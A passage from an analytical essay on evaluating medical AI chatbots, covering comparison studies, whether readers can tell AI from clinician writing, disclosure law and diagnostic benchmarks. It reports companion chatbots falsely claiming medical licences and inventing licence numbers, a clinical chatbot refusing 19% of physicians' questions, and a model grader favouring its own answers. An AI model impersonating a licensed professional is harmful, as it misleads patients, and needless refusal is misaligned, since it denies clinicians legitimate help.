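All the statistically significant differences were between the three general models and the other three systems. Each of the 12 physicians ranked the general models above the medical products. They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were by one mark. A single rating is therefore unreliable, but each system's average is more trustworthy because it draws on 300 ratings.

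The two medical products seem to have lost for different reasons. UpToDate's chatbot refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. Refusals don't help a doctor who needs an answer, but they, rather than poor answers, may account for most of the chatbot's deficit. If the raters gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's.

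OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, and the paper concludes that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. A later analysis only partly supports this. When a referee asked for a breakdown of errors, the researchers sorted 101 notes that raters had left on low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence received 52 of the 153 error labels and Gemini received eight. Only four of OpenEvidence's labels were for factual errors, about as many as GPT-5.2 and Claude had, but 12 were for leaving out information critical to safety, which is a more serious problem than poor layout. The counts are rough because notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards. The physicians separately flagged harmful content and invented facts, and the six systems did not differ significantly on those flags.

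### What the referees and the companies objected to

Anyone can download MedQA and HealthBench, so the general models may have seen the questions during training. One referee thought this highly likely, and OpenEvidence later posted examples of LLMs that apparently recognised common test questions and knew the answers. This is a good reason to distrust those two tests, but the hospital's own questions were never public, and the general models won there too. OpenEvidence is also in a weak position to dismiss examinations, because in 2025 it announced the first perfect score by an AI on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, as the epidemiologist Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering*.

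HealthBench was a further problem because OpenAI wrote the test and also made the model that came top. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading as well. The referees feared that OpenAI's model would naturally write the kind of answer that OpenAI's marking scheme rewarded. OpenEvidence complained that in one example it lost 20% for not using a particular email header. The authors' panel of graders from three companies reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the graders were also being tested. One referee wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies," and the authors agreed to that referee's request to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

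The test setup may also have favoured the general models. The team queried them through programming interfaces with fixed settings, but had to type questions into the medical products' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits may have affected the replies. The medical products' answers to MedQA and HealthBench dated from autumn 2025, while the general models' dated from February 2026. All the answers to the hospital's questions were from February. A referee suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the authors refused, arguing that length and layout are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is reasonable for someone deciding which product to use, but it makes the study a poor guide to whether medical tuning itself helps. The authors concede that they cannot confidently explain the result, because the companies do not disclose how their systems work.

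Two products are also a small sample for judging specialisation. After the referees objected, the authors dropped their pooled comparison of the two types of system and a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial. They also cited NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical advice. A referee had pointed out that a medical product narrowly beat the best general model on that test.

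The companies responded more harshly than the referees. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology, Spichak reported, and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Eric Oermann, a co-author, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the study, since the authors had released the marking scheme and some sample questions but not the full set. Whatever the authors' motives, the raters did not know whose answers they were reading. UpToDate's complaint matters more, because the choice of questions could have affected the result and outsiders cannot check that choice.

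### Physicians who preferred OpenEvidence

A study from later that June suggests how much the questions matter. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. For each question, physicians from the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers at a time and chose the better one on five criteria. The 149 raters came from 36 states.

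OpenEvidence won on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win difference (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) was 25 percentage points, compared with about −2 for Claude and Gemini and −21 for GPT-5.5. Its lead was largest, at 39 points, on the quality of its sources, which a literature-search product should be good at. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, less accurate 15%, and about equal 40%.

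OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers is affiliated with the company and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation, and slightly more than half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, by 23 points on accuracy compared with 34 among account holders, so familiarity cannot explain the whole lead. Physicians took a median of about two minutes to read two answers and give five ratings, which is enough time to form an impression of accuracy but not to check many facts.

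Each study took its questions from doctors using the type of system that won. The NYU questions came from doctors using GPT, and Feng's team used questions that doctors had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Many of the published examples from Feng's set are short look-ups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model. If many doctors divide their questions this way, each study tested its winner on the kind of question doctors already prefer to ask it.

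This cannot be the full explanation, because OpenEvidence also won on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng's team tried, though by a smaller margin of 14 points on accuracy. It had lost on HealthBench in the NYU study, but those answers were nine months older, and LLMs graded them against fixed criteria, whereas Feng's physicians chose between two answers. OpenEvidence may have improved, or the criteria may give credit for things that doctors don't much care about.

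Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians had judged. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the models' combined ranking barely correlated with the physicians' ranking. Yet the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. So LLM graders are unreliable for ranking systems, but a bias towards general models may not be enough to explain the NYU result.

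### ChatGPT for Clinicians

Comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 mixes the effect of medical adaptation with any difference between the underlying models. OpenAI provided a closer comparison in April 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified American health professionals. It runs on GPT-5.4, which the general public could also use, and adds search of millions of peer-reviewed sources, citations, and reusable templates for tasks such as writing referral letters.

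OpenAI released a new test with it, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third came from deliberate attempts to expose the models' weaknesses. OpenAI then filtered the set so that the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. As in HealthBench, physicians set the standard for the answers. The launch scores, as given in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, were:

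| Source of the answers | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The medical version scored 10.9 points higher than the same model without the additions, while GPT-5.4 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5. On this test, adapting the product helped far more than several updates to the general model, which is the opposite of what the argument from scale would lead us to expect. Some of the gain may come from access to a good search engine, and OpenAI has not shown how much each addition contributed.

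The way OpenAI chose the tasks complicates both comparisons. Suppose a model and a group of doctors each fail 20 of 100 questions, but only five of those questions are the same. On a test made up of the 20 questions the model failed, the model would score 0% and the doctors 75%, although they did equally well on the full set. The doctors who probed for weaknesses presumably tested OpenAI's own models. If so, the selection put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against both the physicians and rival models, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.4 beat them.

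However, the same selection probably exaggerates the benefit of adaptation. Questions that a plain model answers badly leave the most room for improvement, and the developers may have set up the clinical version with those same weaknesses in mind. The gain would be smaller on ordinary questions, which the plain model already answers well. OpenAI also reported that doctors tried 6,924 conversations from their everyday work before the launch and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate. That figure is little help in judging the value of adaptation without the corresponding one for plain GPT-5.4.

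The physicians' score of 43.7 also needs careful interpretation. The marking scheme awards points for each listed item an answer includes, and a doctor replying to a colleague has little reason to include them all. LLMs tend to give more thorough, or at least longer, answers. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, which used a different test with a similar scoring method, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers. Scores rose by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale for every extra 1,000 characters. The physicians' score measures how well their written replies met OpenAI's criteria on unusually hard tasks, which is quite different from how well they practise.

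These are launch scores, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A newer general model may have closed some of the gap, but the clinical version can run on newer models too.

### Tuned models and their own base models

The cleanest way to measure the effect of medical training is to compare a tuned model with the exact model its developers started from. This is possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Warner and colleagues made several such comparisons on 19 tests with checkable answers. They summarised the results as a win rate, roughly how often a model outscored the others they tested. In the names below, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size.

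| Tuned model | Base model | Win rate of base | Win rate of tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Tuning helped the smallest model most and did not help the largest. Five pairs from different developers cannot establish a trend, and two of the gains are doubtful. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for its base model, which would be almost no improvement. Baichuan-M2's developers also trained it to reason at length before answering, which its base model does not do, so some of its gain is probably unrelated to medicine.

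A better base model can improve results more than medical tuning does. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model the same size as MedGemma 4B, had a win rate of about 0.48, well above MedGemma's 0.378. A newer general model also slightly outperformed Baichuan-M2, 0.559 to 0.552. Hospitals that want a small private model should therefore compare tuned models with the latest general models, not only with the older ones they were built on.

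The results changed when models had to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. Baichuan-M3 beat its base model by 0.568 to 0.516, and Baichuan-M2 beat the general model that had narrowly outscored it. Perhaps medical training teaches a large model less about medicine than about how to answer a medical question. But LLMs graded these answers, so the tuned models may partly have learned a style that LLM graders score highly. Tuning can also have side effects. Warner's team found that medically tuned models were more likely to ignore instructions about the format of an answer, which is a problem for a hospital that wants to feed the output into other software.

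Retrieval further reduces the benefit of tuning. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the titles of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and asked them to write the conclusions. Three LLMs scored each attempt from 0 to 5 against the real conclusion. The table shows the results for one pair of models.

| What the model received | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B |
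|---|---|---|
| The title, with step-by-step instructions | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| The title and summaries found by search, five per query | 2.37 | 2.68 |
| The title and summaries of exactly the right studies | 2.58 | 2.72 |

Medical training added 0.40 points when the models had no documents, but only 0.14 when they had the right ones. Giving the untuned model the right documents added 0.81. MedGemma kept a lead of 0.31 when working from five search results per query, some of them irrelevant, which is closer to a real search. Ha and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that retrieval largely neutralises the advantage of tuning. The margins of error are about 0.2 on each score, so the differences of 0.14 and 0.31 are both uncertain. Size also mattered, as a larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 2.90 without documents, which was better than MedGemma with the right ones.

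In the same experiment, the researchers reversed the factual claims in every summary. All the models wrote fluent conclusions based on the false evidence, and their scores fell to about 1. Medical training did not prevent the drop, as MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98. If a model bases its answers on whatever it retrieves, those answers are only as reliable as the collection it searches, so a publisher's checked articles are worth paying for even if its model is ordinary.

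### Language and the kind of task

Most of these studies used English. Zhao's team tested ten systems in Chinese, mainly against Chinese guidelines, and published the results in November 2026. The two medical systems ranked first and second overall. Baichuan-M4, from a Chinese developer, scored 0.563 out of 1. OpenEvidence scored 0.449, almost the same as the best general model, Kimi-K3, at 0.446. An answer containing any critical safety error scored zero.

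All ten systems could recall what guidelines recommend, each answering at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions correctly, so this test gives no reason to choose a medical model over a general one. The systems differed more when they had to apply a guideline to a patient. On short written cases that stated the question and gave the necessary facts, the medical model Baichuan-M4 scored 0.658, and the best general model scored 0.453. In obstetrics and gynaecology, Baichuan-M4 scored 0.533, and no other system exceeded 0.262.

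The hardest cases consisted of a full laboratory report with little background and no stated problem. In one, about a patient with fatty liver disease, a complete answer had to pick out the relevant results, calculate an index of liver scarring, name the guideline that interprets it, apply that guideline to the patient and recommend what to do next. OpenEvidence came first on these reports with a score of 0.447, after finishing seventh on the short cases. It was best at the calculations and at applying the rules. Baichuan-M4 was best at naming the right guideline but worst of the ten systems at recommending the next step, where GPT-5.6 did best.

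Some of this reflects the marking, because an answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not naming a source, usually a Chinese one, even when the question had not asked for it. This favours a product designed to cite Chinese guidelines. But language and local knowledge cannot explain everything, because six of the general model families were also Chinese, and the American OpenEvidence beat all of them on the laboratory reports. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from two products, one of which they had to use through its website.

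Medical training is therefore most likely to help a small model that runs without good documents to search, provided no newer general model of the same size is better. For large models, adding reliable sources, citations, local guidelines and task-specific instructions is more promising than medical training. A doctor looking up a dose or a guideline may well get a better answer from a product with these additions, while a strong general model remains a good choice for an unusual case that requires open-ended reasoning.

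The *JAMA* paper is partly right that tests of plain models understate what AI can do. OpenAI gained 10.9 points on its hardest tasks, a substantial improvement, although the company measured it on its own test. But buying a medical product does not guarantee that gain. In the NYU study, physicians rated two of the best-known such products no higher than the free summary at the top of a Google search.

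## Whether people can tell a chatbot from a clinician

In the NYU study, physicians rated answers without knowing which system had written them. Researchers use a similar method to test whether readers can tell a chatbot's writing from a clinician's. Suppose the woman with high calcium sends her question to a clinic, and a doctor and a chatbot each write a reply. A reader sees one reply, unlabelled, and guesses who wrote it. After many such guesses, the researchers compare the share that were correct with the 50% expected from random guessing when half the replies come from the chatbot.

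Readers who guess at random will be right about half the time, so a result near 50% means that they can't tell the replies apart. A result well above 50% means that they sometimes can. A result well below 50% suggests that they notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

People can sometimes tell a chatbot from a doctor by clues unrelated to medicine. Chatbots tend to write more than busy doctors, so a reader could do well just by counting words. Readers may also recognize a chatbot by its bullet points or a doctor by typing errors. In a live conversation, an odd pause or a synthetic voice could reveal the chatbot. Researchers can remove these clues, but each removal makes the test less like the messages patients actually receive.

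### Replies to patients' messages

In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) ran an early test of whether people can tell a chatbot's medical replies from a clinician's. They took ten medical questions that patients had sent to one clinician, along with the clinician's replies. In January 2023 they put the questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and asked for replies of about the same length. They corrected the clinician's typing errors and deleted ChatGPT's suggestions to consult the patient's own provider. The analysis covered 392 American adults, who each saw all ten questions with one reply to each. Participants knew that five of the replies came from a chatbot, and they could earn up to $3 extra for guessing correctly.

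Participants correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's replies and 65.1% of the clinician's. If a reader recognises some replies for certain and guesses the rest at random, 65% accuracy corresponds to recognising 30% of them and guessing half of the other 70% correctly. The paper's description of the replies as "weakly distinguishable" is fair. It also remarks on how close the two rates are, but the design makes that almost inevitable. Someone who attributes five replies to the chatbot and is wrong about two of them must also have attributed two of the chatbot's five replies to the clinician.

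Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85.7% depending on the question. In the paper's sample question, a patient asks how to lower their blood sugar. The clinician's reply opens with "It comes down to weight loss" and lists "bread pasta and rice" without a comma, while ChatGPT's reads like a leaflet. The study had only one clinician, and one with a more formal style might have been harder to tell from the chatbot. The researchers also told participants about the chatbot and offered to pay them for spotting it. A patient who receives a reply from a clinic has less reason to be suspicious and would probably notice less.

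Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust a health chatbot with different tasks. They trusted it less with tasks where the medical stakes were higher.

| Job | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Share answering 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments, insurance and other logistics | 3.94 | 79.6% |
| Preventive care, such as vaccines and screening | 3.52 | 63.3% |
| Diagnostic advice about symptoms | 2.90 | 38.8% |
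| Treatment advice | 2.89 | 38.3% |

Participants who were good at spotting the chatbot did not trust chatbots significantly more or less than the others did. But the trust ratings describe opinions of chatbots in general, not reactions to the replies participants had just read. Someone who distrusts treatment advice from chatbots may still follow it if they think a doctor wrote it.

### When physicians guess

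Nov's team kept most of the clinician's style and matched only the length. Brodeur and colleagues (2024 preprint) removed nearly all of the style from the answers in their emergency department comparison to keep the raters blinded. Software extracted the disease names from each answer, and an LLM spelled out the abbreviations, so "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". The raters saw only a ranked list of up to five diagnoses. Brodeur's team reports that a physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error, in which the software had turned a list of diagnoses into a list of tests.

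The two raters, both members of the research team, mostly answered "can't tell" when asked about the source. One did so 83.6% of the time and correctly identified the source 15.2% of the time. The other did so 94.4% of the time and was correct 3.1% of the time.

A score of 15.2% doesn't necessarily mean the first physician did worse than chance, because a "can't tell" answer is not a wrong guess. The physician's percentages for correct guesses and "can't tell" answers add up to 98.8%. If both are shares of all the lists, the physician guessed on only 16.4% of them, or about 150 lists, and was right about 93% of the time, which would be much better than chance. However, the main text of the *Science* article doesn't state the denominator. If 15.2% is instead a share of the guesses alone, the physician was wrong about 85% of the time. On either reading the guesses were far from random, so even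 the bare lists apparently contained some clue to their source.

Both physicians declined to guess the source of most of the blinded lists, so their opinion of AI can have affected only a minority of the scores. But this is weak evidence that doctors can't recognise AI writing, because the researchers had removed nearly all the writing.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tested whether physicians could tell full prose written by AI from an expert's. Their system, Dr. CaBot, ran on OpenAI's o3 and wrote diagnostic discussions like those invited experts give at the *New England Journal* case conferences. The developers gave the model two published discussions of similar cases and told it to copy their style. They also discouraged bullet points and concluding sections, and adjusted the system after feedback from physicians.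 Five physicians in internal medicine, three of them trainees, read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and said which was which. They were right in 16 of 62 judgements, or 26%.

These physicians nearly always gave a definite answer, and they were usually wrong. The table compares the three studies, assuming that Brodeur's percentages are shares of all the lists.

| Readers | Right | Wrong | "Can't tell" | Right, as a share of guesses |
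|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, patient messages (Nov and colleagues) | 65% | 35% | – | 65% |
| First physician, bare lists (Brodeur and colleagues) | 15.2% | 1.2% | 83.6% | 93% |
| Second physician, bare lists (Brodeur and colleagues) | 3.1% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 55% |
| Five physicians, full discussions (Buckley and colleagues) | 26% | 74% | One case, counted as wrong | 26% |

The third row is the least reliable. The preprint, which included three more cases, gave the second physician's "can't tell" rate as 84.6%, which would mean that most of this physician's guesses were wrong.

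The CaBot result is unlikely to be due to chance. A reader who mislabels one discussion in a pair will normally mislabel the other too, so the 62 judgements amount to about 31 independent ones, of which eight were right. Random guessing would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, only about 1% of the time. But there were only five readers, and they may have shared the same mistaken idea of how AI writes.

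Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians could not distinguish CaBot's discussions from the experts', though strictly speaking the physicians did tell them apart but mislabeled them. One physician took a CaBot discussion for a human's because of its "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history", and saw "AI speech patterns" in the expert's. While still blinded, the physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher on all four measures of quality. Perhaps they assumed that the better discussion was the expert's. If so, the result depends on an outdated belief about AI, and physicians who now know how well these systems write might guess differently.

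### Voice and video

Speech gives a listener more clues than text, including tone, timing and how the speaker handles an interruption. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's test of AMIE in live video calls. Professional actors played patients and spoke either to AMIE, which ran on Gemini 3 models, or to primary care physicians. AMIE waits for a silence before it replies and stops when the patient interrupts. It had no face on the screen, so the researchers asked the physicians to turn their cameras off, which made the comparison fairer but removed the clue a patient would notice first on an ordinary video call.

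The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their conditions, but preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership. They evidently noticed a difference in manner, but this doesn't show that they recognised AMIE as a machine. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 120 simulated video visits that included Google's earlier system and used "interface-blinded" patient actors. Both studies were designed to measure the quality of the consultations, and neither lists among its main findings whether the actors could guess the source, so they are little help in judging whether a patient on a call would mistake the AI for a clinician.

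CaBot also produces narrated slide presentations, and its developers instructed it to say "uh" and "um" to sound human. The physicians in their source-guessing test judged only the written discussions.

### When good writing stops being a clue to accuracy

Readers have some reason to treat clear writing as a sign of competence when the writer is a person. Suppose 80 of every 100 medical replies from people are correct, and 90% of the correct replies are clearly written but only half of the wrong ones are. That makes 72 clear, correct replies and 10 clear, wrong ones, so a clear reply is right 88% of the time. If a chatbot is also right 80% of the time but writes everything clearly, a clear reply from it is still right only 80% of the time, and readers can't use clarity to judge which of its replies are correct.

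When Ha's team gave chatbots reversed evidence, the chatbots wrote fluent conclusions based on it. A reader who can't tell that advice came from a chatbot may therefore trust its mistakes as much as a doctor's well-written advice.

MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 300 people without medical expertise evaluated replies from doctors on an online health platform and replies from an LLM. Physicians had already sorted the LLM's replies into high and low accuracy. The participants could not effectively distinguish the AI's replies from the doctors'. In its full title, the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), reports that people viewed the AI's replies as equally valid "despite low accuracy". According to the preprint, someone who follows a wrong reply may delay treatment or get the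 wrong treatment.

A physician can catch some of these errors by checking the content. An endocrinologist would notice if a reply to the woman with high calcium left out parathyroid hormone, however well written it was. But clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The woman has much less medical knowledge to check the reply against, and may never have heard of the hormone.

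### What an AI label changes

The obvious remedy is to tell readers when a machine wrote the advice, and such labels affect how people judge it. According to MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* (2024), psychologists at the University of Würzburg found that people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even if they could assume that a doctor had produced it with an AI's help.

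That last result, like the survey in the ACP's own paper, counts against the AMA's and ACP's expectation that a clinician's involvement will preserve trust. But the result supports their broader claim that patients care who is advising them.

A label's main weakness is that it doesn't show which replies are wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a label leads a fifth of readers to ignore the chatbot's reply. The label then stops two of the ten wrong replies from doing harm, but it also causes readers to ignore 18 correct ones. Whether the label helps overall depends on how dangerous the wrong replies are and what readers do instead. Readers who see a doctor promptly may lose only time, but the label could leave those who do nothing worse off.

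Patients still have good reason to want replies labeled as coming from a chatbot or a clinician. They may want to know whom they are confiding in, or ask for a person, and a clinic that conceals who wrote a reply takes that choice away. Honesty is a reason to label replies however accurate the chatbot is, but to catch errors, patients need information they can check. A reply that cites its source, or tells a patient that her diagnosis depends on a hormone test she hasn't mentioned, gives her a question to take to a doctor.

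### Disclosure and impersonation law

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to put a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, with instructions for reaching a person. A message needs no notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. That exemption makes sense if the review reliably catches errors, but if the provider only skims the draft, the patient gets the chatbot's advice without a label or a proper check. A second California law, Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to use wording that implies a licensed professional is providing the advice.

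Other states have used older laws. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with customisable characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a court to stop the unlawful practice of medicine under the state's Medical Practice Act. The Act does not require the state to show that anyone was injured, which helps because harm from a single conversation can be hard to trace. But the Act prohibits "any person" from practising without a licence, so the company may argue that no person is practising medicine when a fictional character replies.

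Character.AI was not the only such service. In June, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported on a test of ten companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made character, or wrote a description to generate a doctor, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false number when prompted. Someone who has just invented a doctor presumably knows that the doctor isn't real. A ready-made character with a licence number is more likely to mislead, because the number suggests that a medical board has checked the doctor's competence.

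State attorneys general are also relying on consumer protection, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). These laws work well against chatbots that claim false credentials, because a licence number is either genuine or not, but they are harder to apply when a chatbot says it is a chatbot and gives bad advice.

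CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a private lawsuit in which the plaintiff accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who seek health advice. Another private lawsuit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. People who use ChatGPT generally know that it is a program, so a label saying so would have told these men little or nothing new.

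Some states have gone beyond requiring disclosure. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban can protect people who know they are talking to a machine but would follow its bad advice anyway. It also denies them any good advice, so the case for a ban depends on how well these systems perform and what care people would otherwise get.

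## AI and physicians on written diagnostic cases

AI now diagnoses written cases correctly more often than the general physicians researchers have compared it with. The best-known evidence comes from two papers published in *Science* in 2026. In April, Brodeur and colleagues reported how OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 performed on several kinds of case. In October, Microsoft researchers published the peer-reviewed results of their AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which starts with a few facts about a patient and has to request the rest. The size of the lead depends a good deal on which cases the researchers chose and what help the physicians had.

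### The April paper

On the 143 published case conferences, o1-preview scored 78.3%, but there is no physicians' score for the full set. Brodeur's team compared it with physicians on 101 of those cases, which the physicians had attempted in an earlier study, and o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4, though GPT-4 did better on five of them.

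The journal publishes the answers, so the model might have read some of them in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and accuracy on the later cases was still high, so memorization can explain only a small part of the score.

The team also asked o1-preview which test to order next, and two physicians compared its answers with what the patient's own doctors had done. They judged 87.5% of the choices exactly right, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful. The scale did not account for a test's price or risks, so a model would not have been marked down for ordering tests too freely.

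Three more experiments reused cases that physicians had answered in earlier studies.

| Experiment | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians | Lead over physicians significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores for written reasoning, 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 | Yes |
| Median score for management, 5 cases | 89% | 42% | 34% | Yes |
| Median score for diagnosis, 6 "landmark" cases | 97% | 92% | 74% | No |

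The management result is the most striking. Each case described a patient and asked a series of questions about what to do next, and 25 experts had agreed how to mark the answers. The physicians could use their usual reference sources, so a lack of references doesn't explain the gap. The marking may have favoured an LLM's fuller answers, as on HealthBench Professional, but GPT-4 is also an LLM and scored only 42%, about the same as physicians who had access to it, so fuller answers alone can't explain the 89% score. However, there were only five cases, and the estimated lead over the physicians ranged from 38 to 59 percentage points.

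The first row deserves less weight because it measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and a physician may reason soundly but write little of it down.

The landmark cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, and their owners have never published them, so no model can have memorised them. o1-preview's estimated lead over physicians was 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. With six cases and one answer to each, the experiment could not distinguish a very large advantage from none.

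The other null result concerns "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a physician should consider at once even if they are unlikely, such as a heart attack in a patient with chest pain. Given only the information available at triage, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or trainees. In a quarter of the cases it listed 62% or fewer. This experiment was also small, with only 18 answers from the model, but considering these diagnoses matters more to a patient's safety than writing up the case well.

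The model's estimates of disease probability before and after a test result were also only slightly better than GPT-4's. Estimates from the 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions varied much more than either model's. The landmark and cannot-miss results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the model beat physicians in every experiment.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

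The emergency department comparison tested the later o1 model against two attending physicians, using records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The table shows how often the blinded raters judged that each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
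| At admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model o1 was ahead of the better physician by nine patients at triage, eight at the next stage and two at admission. Its lead was statistically significant only at the first two stages. Both o1 and the physicians improved as the record grew, and the physicians improved most between the second and third stages. This suggests the model's advantage lies mainly in generating possible diagnoses when there is little information.

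You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that the headlines about this result depended on two physicians who are not emergency doctors, doing something that emergency doctors don't really do. Both points are right. The two were specialists in internal medicine, and at admission they differed by seven patients, far more than the better one differed from o1. A different pair might have erased or widened the model's lead at that stage. Brodeur and colleagues call the task a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions are mostly about how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. A doctor can make those decisions well without knowing the diagnosis.

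The comparison is still more informative than one based on teaching cases, because nobody picked these patients for being instructive or tidied their records. Such a system could also plausibly provide a second opinion at triage.

### How MAI-DxO works through a case

In all of these experiments, someone else chose what information the model would see. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, also tested how well the diagnostician chooses that information. They turned 304 of the *New England Journal* case conferences, published between 2017 and 2025, into a benchmark called SDBench. The diagnostician, human or AI, reads two or three sentences about a patient and must then ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a single diagnosis.

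Another LLM, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific question or order, and it offers no interpretation. It gives a result that would settle the diagnosis only when the diagnostician orders the exact test that produces it. If the published case contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, because people in early trials took "not available" as a sign that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

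MAI-DxO is software that makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest conditions, with a probability for each, and revises it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best separate those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be as good, and against expensive ones that would add little.
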